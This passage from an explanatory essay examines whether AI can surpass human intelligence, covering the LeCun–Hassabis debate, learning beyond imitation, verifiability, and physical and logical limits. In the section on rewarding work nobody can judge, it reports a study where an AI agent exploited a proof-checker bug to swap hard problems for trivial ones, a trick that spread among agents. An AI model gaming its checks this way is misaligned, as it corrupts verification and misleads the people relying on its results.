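In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said in an interview for The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

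Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and current AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but found it more remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game.

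LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. They write that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

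A small calculation supports the point about functions. Fifty on-off switches have 2⁵⁰ settings, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, so there are 2 to the power of 1.13 × 10¹⁵ rules that give a yes or a no for each setting. If a brain stores 10¹⁵ bits, it has far too few possible states to represent them all. But a machine with a thousand times the memory would have the same problem with 60 switches. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless tables with nothing to understand, so the calculation does not show that machines have an interesting advantage.

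Goldfeder and colleagues give a more telling example from chess. They deny that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, is objectively good at the game. He is good for a human, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. If evolution fitted people for survival and little else, they may be just as far from the best possible performance in mathematics or engineering. LeCun scorns the idea that larger language models will lead to superintelligence, but his premise leaves more room for AI to surpass people than Hassabis's does. His paper even sets the goal of an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and handle tasks they can't.

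### What universality would rule out

If Deutsch is right, people could understand any explanation a machine could, given enough time and the right tools, so the gap between an AI and people could not be like the gap between people and insects. That would rule out one extreme kind of quality superintelligence, but not the kind Bostrom defined, which only has to do things that people can't do in practice. It would not rule out speed or collective superintelligence either.

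Universality also guarantees little about results. By Deutsch's own account, people could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years while inventing almost nothing. He told Harris that AIs could differ from people in the quality of their knowledge as well as in speed and memory. A large enough difference in knowledge could decide who cures a disease or proves a theorem.

Deutsch expects technology to close the gap in speed and memory between humans and AI, because the advances that improve AI will also produce better brain implants. Harris asked what would happen if the implants were harder to build than the AI, which Deutsch thought a bit implausible. But even if the implants arrived in time, their users would keep up with AI by thinking far faster and remembering far more than anyone alive today.

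## Whether a system trained on human work can surpass it

Deutsch, Hassabis and LeCun were arguing about what minds can do in general. A narrower doubt applies to current AI models, because they start by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model that reproduced human writing perfectly would write as well as people do, mistakes included. Better training would therefore bring a model closer to the human level but never past it.

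A system trained on human work may be able to surpass it. It is reasonable to expect a machine that copies one person to do no better than that person, but a model learns from millions of people at once, and some of the text it must predict is harder to predict than it was to write. Developers also no longer rely on human examples alone, since they reward models for getting results.

### Pooling many people's judgement

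Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single expert. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other cases.

| Experts voting | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
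|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

A vote does worse than a single expert on a question that most experts get wrong, as the last column shows. The gain in the middle column also depends on the experts making different mistakes, as it did for copies of one AI.

A model that learns to predict many people can act like a vote among them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small networks on games from the website Lichess, limiting each network to games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data included the moves and outcomes but not the rules, and the networks received no reward for winning.

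The results depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable option. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make various blunders, each chosen by at most 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that gives every player equal weight can't beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, because its expected result is the average of theirs.

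At a sampling temperature near zero, the networks that had learned from players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. That put the first network 450 to 500 points above the best players in its data, which gives it odds of roughly 15 to 1 against them on the Elo scale. The network that had learned from players below 1,500 did not get past 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is much like a player rated 1,500 who also makes random blunders, and a vote removes random blunders. The gap between players rated 1,500 and 2,000 involves more than random blunders. Players rated 1,500 also choose more similar moves, which leaves less variety for the vote to exploit.

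Zhang and colleagues stress that pooling removes errors, and that their experiment is not evidence that a model could find solutions no human expert could devise. The experiment does refute the simplest version of the objection, since a model trained only to imitate players outplayed all of them. They also proved that the effect occurs when each expert is good at a different part of a task. A model that matched a good specialist in every field would be more capable overall than any one person, but not necessarily more capable than a large organisation, which can also pool its members' judgement.

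### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more than human-level ability. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model given 8,633 has to factorise it to predict the rest. When the primes are large, no known method lets an ordinary computer factorise their product in a reasonable time.

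Predicting ordinary text can also take more ability than writing it. Scientists writing the results section of a chemistry paper report what happened in their experiment, but predicting those results in advance requires understanding the chemistry. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict word by word as it goes. A system that can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make need not be prone to them itself.

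Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. Critics on LessWrong objected that this compares two different kinds of thing. They argued that human brains also predict what their senses will receive, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had meant only to answer people who thought that training on human text could not make a model smarter than the people who wrote it.

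Training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but this doesn't show that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would achieve that improvement. One commenter pointed out that the internet contains worked examples of encryption keys, but that no one expects a language model to learn to break such keys from them.

Predicting text well also differs from answering well. If a prompt looks like the start of a weak student's essay, the best prediction is a weak essay, even if the model could produce a better one. In pretraining, an answer that no person would have written counts as an error, even if it is brilliant. So even if pretraining gives a model abilities that its sources lacked, developers need some other method to get the model to use those abilities.

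### Learning from results

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without training on any human games. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

1. The network starts with random numbers, so its first guesses are useless.
2. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore and its estimates to judge the positions they lead to.
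3. The program counts how often the search explored each move. Moves that keep leading to good positions get more attention, so these counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
4. When the game ends, the program records the result.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's counts and its estimates move towards the actual results.
6. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

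Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search uses 500 of its 800 trials on it. Training then pushes that probability towards 500 ÷ 800 = 62.5%. Next time, the network immediately suggests a move that it previously needed a search to find, and the new search can start from there and look further ahead. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

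This process doesn't depend on human ability, so human ability can't limit it. But the method needs exact rules, practice that uses few resources, and an undisputed winner, which most human work lacks.

Some work comes close, because a computer can check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mathematics answers, software tests, valid proofs and scores in a simulator as examples. In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes the features of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

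### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

That last case suggests that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

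| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks eight times better on one attempt, yet it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models they started from solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.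 When Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

They did find that one method, distillation, expanded what a model could solve. Distillation trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, and it raised the success rate at every number of attempts. But the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. If reinforcement learning could never expand what a model can solve, the imitation ceiling would still apply to the most capable model, though at the level of the base model's luckiest attempts.

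*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that supports the same conclusion. One family of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

Yet newer experiments have shown that reinforcement learning can also produce new reasoning strategies. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a small language of letters, so they knew all its rules. They trained a network from scratch on single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Then they gave it strings to reduce to a single letter and rewarded it only for the right final letter. The harder strings needed more steps than the network had room to write.

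Even with 1,024 attempts, the base model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the network could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were never in its training data, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", which combines the two steps above, and it reused them on new problems. A network that only copied its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stopped improving, because it also copied the invalid steps in some of those attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then got a similar result with an ordinary language model that simplified logical circuits.

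Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right because the answer depends on the base model. If the model sometimes solves the whole task, reinforcement learning makes it do so more often. If it can do every step but never combines them, there may be nothing to reward. If it can't do the steps, it needs more basic training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve because they had no successes to reward, but a modest number of examples of combined steps was enough to start the learning.

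The starting problem has other solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model scored higher, even with 256 attempts, after a teacher gave it guidance on problems at the edge of its ability. This method again requires a teacher. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that a model can learn behaviour it previously had almost no chance of producing, if the rewards are correct and frequent enough to guide it there.

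The dispute may also matter less than it seems. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one counts. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. One can describe this as bringing out an ability the model already had, but nobody could have used the model for that task before training.

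Most new mathematics combines known steps in a new order. Even if reinforcement learning can only find such combinations and make them reliable, it could still do an enormous amount of work that no person has done. The AI proofs of 2026 test this better than any benchmark does, because no human text contained them.

### Running out of human text

Developers may also run out of good text for pretraining, a problem Genewein and colleagues call the data wall. Models have been growing faster than the supply of new human writing, and one estimate cited in their paper has the shortage arriving within this decade. AI systems can produce as much text as anyone wants, but a model trained on its own output may get worse.

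Suppose that one sentence in a thousand in the original data mentions some rare fact. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the fact is missing, later models can't learn it. Over many generations, rare material disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of degeneration in 2024 when they repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones.

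That experiment shows only that unselected output is a bad replacement for the original human data, though people often take it to show that generated data are useless. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models did not collapse if the researchers added the generated data to the human data.

Selecting the best outputs helps even more. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts and a program can tell which 5. The next model can then train on those 5, which are far better than the first model's typical work. AlphaZero learned entirely from games it played against itself. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and the rules of the game determined who had won. In both cases, the new data contain information from outside the model.

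Genewein and colleagues expect developers to get more such data from simulations, from agents that act in the world and from conversations with huge numbers of users. They conclude that the data wall may slow progress but need not stop it. They also report that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more. The premise that AI models learn only from human text is therefore becoming less accurate.

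### Whether machines can form new concepts

A model might combine human ideas better than anyone and still be unable to produce a fundamentally new one. Lerchner calls this limit the abstraction barrier. He thinks that forming concepts requires an agent with experiences. On his view, people turned the physical world into concepts such as force and cause and wrote them down as symbols, and a computer can rearrange those symbols but can't go back to the world to find concepts that people missed.

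Genewein, Lerchner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

A model trained only on pre-Newtonian books probably could not have developed the physics that followed, but no person in 1650 could have done it either. Thousands of people worked on it for more than two centuries, using telescopes, magnets and precise clocks. Someone with only pre-Newtonian books would have lacked the observations that made the new theories necessary. If the model failed, the reason might be that it had no access to experiments, rather than that it was unable to form concepts.

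It is also hard to say what counts as a new concept. Newton and Leibniz built calculus out of older ideas about areas, tangents and infinite sums. The shortcuts in the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues were clearly combinations of known steps, but many human ideas may be combinations too. Unless Lerchner can say how a new concept differs from a combination of existing ones, nobody can check whether a machine has formed a new concept.

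The argument gives a good reason to think that training on human work alone is not enough to surpass it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence may have to form concepts from raw observations and test them against reality. Progress would then depend partly on how fast chemicals react and cells grow. Even then, the barrier would not rule out collective superintelligence.

Researchers have begun to run smaller versions of the thought experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion adjustable numbers that learned only from English text published before 1931. It quotes Hassabis's question of whether a model whose knowledge ended in 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The researchers haven't tried to answer that question, but they tested whether models of this kind could write programs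 in Python, which appeared 60 years after the training texts end.

The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models trained on the modern web, although the larger of them did slightly better. Every correct solution was a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but making that change suggests it had some grasp of inverse operations.

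This is weak evidence either way. The models are small by current standards, and their training texts are full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of compute, training on uncorrected scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Information from after the cutoff also leaks in through misdated texts and modern footnotes. Levine and colleagues' model, for example, contains information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events, since a model that can describe events after its cutoff has probably seen later text. Telling a current model to pretend the year is 1911 doesn't solve the problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove the model's information about later events.

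A simpler test is to see how current models handle research published after their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse on such papers, and concludes that much of their apparent skill at science comes from having seen similar work. This is a good reason for caution about benchmarks built from old papers, but models that do worse on unfamiliar problems can still solve some of them, as the AI proofs of 2026 show. Lerchner's argument gives no way to tell whether any of those proofs contains a new concept in his sense.

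### Rewarding work that nobody can judge

Reinforcement learning can take a model past human ability only if something can tell good work from bad at that level. This is easy when work is much harder to do than to check. Anyone can multiply two primes to confirm that a factorisation is right, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician would have found. Judging a legal strategy, a history book or a plan for reforming a health service is much harder. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on checkable answers a "bottleneck of verifiability".

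If people judge the work instead, the model learns to produce what people approve of. Up to a point, this is the same as good work. Beyond that point, judges may reject a correct argument they can't follow and reward a wrong one that sounds convincing. The model is then limited by what people can recognise as good. This limit is looser than the one set by imitation, because people can recognise quite a lot of good work that they couldn't produce, such as a good novel.

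Automatic judges have a different weakness, which is that their approvals become less reliable as problems get harder, when people are also least able to notice the mistakes. If a checker accepts every correct answer and one in a thousand wrong ones, it works very well on easy problems. But on a problem so hard that only 10 of 100,000 attempts are correct, it accepts those 10 and about 100 wrong ones. Over 90% of the rewards then go to mistakes, and training makes those mistakes more common.

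Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents tried to report the cheating and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

Developers have several partial answers. AI systems can compete against each other to show which is better, even if nobody can say how good either is. One AI can set problems for another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed breaking a task into parts that weaker judges can handle, although a plan can fail because of how its parts fit together. Genewein and colleagues regard the general problem as unsolved, and think it could stall AI progress or make that progress go wrong.

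Real-world outcomes are the only test of a model's work that does not depend on human understanding. A model can forecast next month's inflation, design a battery or choose between two treatments, and the outcome shows how well it did. But such feedback can be slow and noisy. A model learning from school reforms might wait fifteen years for each result, and even then it would be hard to tell how much the reform had mattered.

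## Limits that apply to any intelligence

No mind, however well trained, can win every game, predict every event or settle every mathematical question. The importance of each limit depends on how far it lies above human performance. A limit just above the human level would refute the claim that machines could far surpass people, while one a trillion times higher would show only that a superintelligence is not all-powerful.

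### How much room different tasks leave

Noughts and crosses leaves no headroom above a competent adult, but other tasks leave more room.

| Task | Best known or possible | Best people |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Never loses | Never lose |
| Guessing a fair coin toss | 50% right | 50% right |
| Solving a Rubik's Cube in few moves | Usually 17 or 18, never more than 20 | Low twenties, with an hour to think |
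| Solving a Rubik's Cube quickly | About 0.1 seconds, by a robot | About 3 seconds |

The last two rows concern the same puzzle. Experts solve it in close to the fewest possible moves, but they take at least 30 times as long as the fastest possible solution. So the room for improvement on a task can depend on how performance is measured.

The cube is unusual because mathematicians have proved what the best possible solution is. Nobody knows the best possible way to run a hospital or design a battery. People usually discover room for improvement in such tasks only when somebody or something does better, so the absence of a better performer is weak evidence that there is no room for improvement.

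### Six ceilings

Ord lists six ceilings at which the growth of AI ability might stop.

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose unbalanced games and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- **Resources.** Even optimal hardware and algorithms have only so much matter and energy to use.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
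- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than something else that uses the same compute.
- **Training data.** The available data may lack the information that some skills require.
- **The starting system.** Progress may stop even earlier because of flaws in the AI that begins it.

The limits on intelligence and resources apply to every mind, while the other four apply to particular machines, and engineers might escape them by building a different machine. Those four limits could still stop progress for a long time, so they challenge the attainability claim rather than the in-principle claim.

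The limit set by available resources is very high. Ord points out that the Sun is only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. But the Sun alone gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what humanity uses.

Some limits reveal little about intelligence. A perfect chess player left with only a king loses to anyone who knows how to checkmate with a king and queen, though the loser may understand chess far better than the winner. People sometimes argue that a superintelligence would not be very impressive because it could not do some impossible thing, such as predict next year's weather day by day. That conclusion follows only if people already do nearly everything that is possible.

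### How far away physics puts the ceiling

Nothing can send a signal faster than light. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on computing speed from the mass of the computer. A computer of mass m has an energy of at most mc², where c is the speed of light, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. One kilogram can therefore process at most about c² ÷ h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰, bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits in a region of a given size and energy.

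The table applies these limits to an object with the mass and size of a brain. It uses 10¹⁵ operations per second as the speed needed to match the brain and assumes a memory of 10¹⁵ bits.

| | Brain | Physical limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 100 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 3 million |
| Processing | About 10¹⁵ operations per second | About 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second | About 10³⁵ |
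| Memory | About 10¹⁵ bits | About 2 × 10⁴² bits | About 10²⁷ |

An operation is not the same as a bit, so the second ratio is very rough, but even a millionfold error would hardly matter. The Landauer limit on energy also allows computation millions of times more energy-efficient than the brain's.

Nobody will ever build a computer that approaches Bremermann's limit, since it would have to turn its entire mass into energy for calculation. These figures show only that physics does not set a ceiling near the human level, and they are almost useless for predicting what engineers will achieve. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that knowing the fundamental limits is not enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

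### What logic rules out

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

This limit, like Gödel's theorem, would apply to a superintelligent computer. It gives people no advantage over such a computer unless the Lucas-Penrose argument succeeds, and people are still far from reaching it. Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states are about the simplest programs whose behaviour is hard to predict. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished proving which of the roughly 17 trillion such machines stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running one that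 stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

At the other end, in 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, if those axioms are consistent. The axioms may first fail to settle a machine's behaviour well below 745 states. But between five states and that point, there could be a vast number of questions with provable answers that no person has found. An AI could answer many of them without contradicting Turing's theorem or Gödel's.

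### AIXI, the formal upper bound

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the best-known attempt to describe the most intelligent agent possible. It is the agent that maximises the Legg-Hutter measure.

1. Consider every program that could be generating the agent's observations and rewards.
2. Discard the programs that contradict what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), much as the Legg-Hutter measure weights environments.
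4. For every possible plan, calculate the expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 otherwise. Action B earns 0.5 if the shorter program is correct and 1 if the longer one is. A's expected reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so AIXI chooses A. If an observation later rules out the shorter program, AIXI switches to B.

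AIXI also explores without a separate rule for curiosity. It performs an experiment when the reward it expects to gain from finding a better plan exceeds the reward it expects to lose by experimenting. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

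Solomonoff's prediction method, which AIXI uses, also has a guaranteed limit on its errors. If the shortest program describing a source of zeros and ones is K bits long, the method's total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 × K, even over an endless sequence. Regular patterns therefore take little evidence to learn, and further evidence eventually improves the predictions very little. Nobody knows whether people are close to this standard, because nobody can calculate K for anything as complicated as a language or a society.

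AIXI can't run on any computer. Step 2 requires knowing what every program would output, but some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Turing's theorem means no general method can identify them. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible in principle. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs of 100 bits, which is about the space needed to store a twelve-letter word. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need 40,000 years.

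In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a better approximation, which learned simple versions of poker and Pac-Man from scratch. Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a large network also approximates Solomonoff's method, since the network has to find compact regularities in a huge variety of data, though they consider the argument incomplete. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's ranking also depends on the choice of reference computer. So AIXI is evidence that one can define a most intelligent agent relative to a set of weights, but it doesn't show how close people or machines can get to that agent.

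### When every extra variable doubles the work

Some problems seem to require trying every possibility. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional choice doubles the work. The table shows how many choices a searcher could handle in about 34 years by checking every combination.

| Combinations checked per second | Choices |
|---|---|
| 1, by a person | 30 |
| 1 billion | 60 |
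| 1 million billion | 80 |

The machine in the bottom row is a million times as fast as the one above it, but can handle only 20 more choices, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If all thinking were like this, even an enormous superintelligence would have a fairly small lead.

Real problems are often not like this, because they contain patterns that make most combinations irrelevant. Suppose that a planner needs either Anna or Ben on each shift, and Anna is away on Monday. Ben must then work on Monday, so the planner can ignore every schedule where he doesn't. Modern programs for such problems make this kind of deduction over and over. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, they also work out which few choices caused it and avoid that combination in future. The 200-terabyte proof about colouring numbers, for example, dealt with 7,825 yes-or-no choices. Checking all 2^7,825 colourings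 would have been hopeless, but a supercomputer finished the proof in about two days.

Approximate answers can also be enough. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route if it can quickly find one that is 1% longer. As Genewein and colleagues note, many limits in complexity theory are worst-case bounds, and practical solutions often do well with far less compute. Encryption is an important exception, because cryptographers remove patterns that a search could exploit. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

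P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no intelligence can have a fast method that works on every such problem, but people don't have one either, so this limit would not keep intelligence near the human level.

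AI systems settled two related questions in late 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded the conjecture as a "warmup" for P≠NP since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of calculating a number from a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for the determinant of a large grid, but the proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications is comparably fast for the permanent. They establish that the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, but the best known method is much slower than this minimum.

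The other result removed a supposed limit, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number greater than zero. In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods faster than this bound allows, so the hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core of the method without human input. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but write that the main ideas were their own.

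The new methods are useless in practice so far. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

where C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until n reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the method simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

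For 27 years, researchers had derived many other limits by assuming the hypothesis was true. Those limits may still hold, but they now need other support. This is a good reason to be more cautious about limits that experts only believe in than about proven ones.

### Does every strength require a weakness?

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems for search in 1997. They proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods perform equally well on average. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others, by the same total amount.

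A similar result holds for prediction. If each digit is 0 or 1, there are eight possible sequences of three digits. One way to predict the third digit from the first two is to repeat the second digit, and another is to reverse it. Each method is right about exactly four of the eight sequences.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses this idea to argue against superintelligence in an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective. He concedes that the theorem counts all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he relies on a broader principle that adapting a brain or a network to one set of problems makes it worse at others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that survives heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, endures hardship better than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. One can define such an organism, but evolution could never produce it. He also cites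 research in which no game-playing program did well across a whole collection of computer games.

The theorem is not a good objection because real-world problems are not a random draw from all possible problems. If 90% of the sequences that actually occur are 000 or 111, and the other six share the remaining 10% equally, repeating the last digit is right 93% of the time and reversing it is right only 7% of the time. Most possible problems have no pattern, and being bad at them has no important consequences.

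Hoel's broader principle is more plausible, but a trade-off limits a mind only once it has reached the boundary of what is possible. Suppose the squares of a mind's scores on two skills cannot add up to more than 10,000. A person scores 30 and 40, and the squares add up to 2,500. A machine scores 60 and 80, which reaches the limit of 10,000. The machine can't improve at one skill without getting worse at the other, but it scores twice as high as the person on both.

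A reader who replied to Hoel made this point without the numbers, and added that software can reorganise itself for each task. Hoel has since acknowledged that single AI systems can do well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Chaos and the value of better measurements

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. The forecast is useful for

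2 × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days.

Measurements ten times better add 2 × log₂10, or about 6.6 days, and measurements a million times better add only about 40. More intelligence can improve the model and the choice of where to measure, but it cannot recover information that no instrument collected.

Real weather may be harder to predict than this formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in the measurements would extend the forecast by less than the last, and no amount of precision could extend it beyond a certain limit. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated with detailed simulations that cutting the starting errors to a tenth of their size would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics by up to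 five days. They put the ultimate limit at about two weeks.

How close this ceiling is to the human level depends on which humans are the standard. A person looking at the sky can predict the weather perhaps a day ahead. National weather services, with satellites and supercomputers, already make useful forecasts nine or ten days ahead. Measured in days of warning, a superintelligence could therefore far outdo an individual but would improve on the weather services by less than a factor of two.

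Chaos also limits only some kinds of knowledge. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular afternoon next July. Sensitivity to small changes can even help someone steer a system. NASA engineers used the complicated gravity of the Earth and Moon to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 to a comet in 1985 with very little fuel.

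### Whether people are already near the ceiling in forecasting

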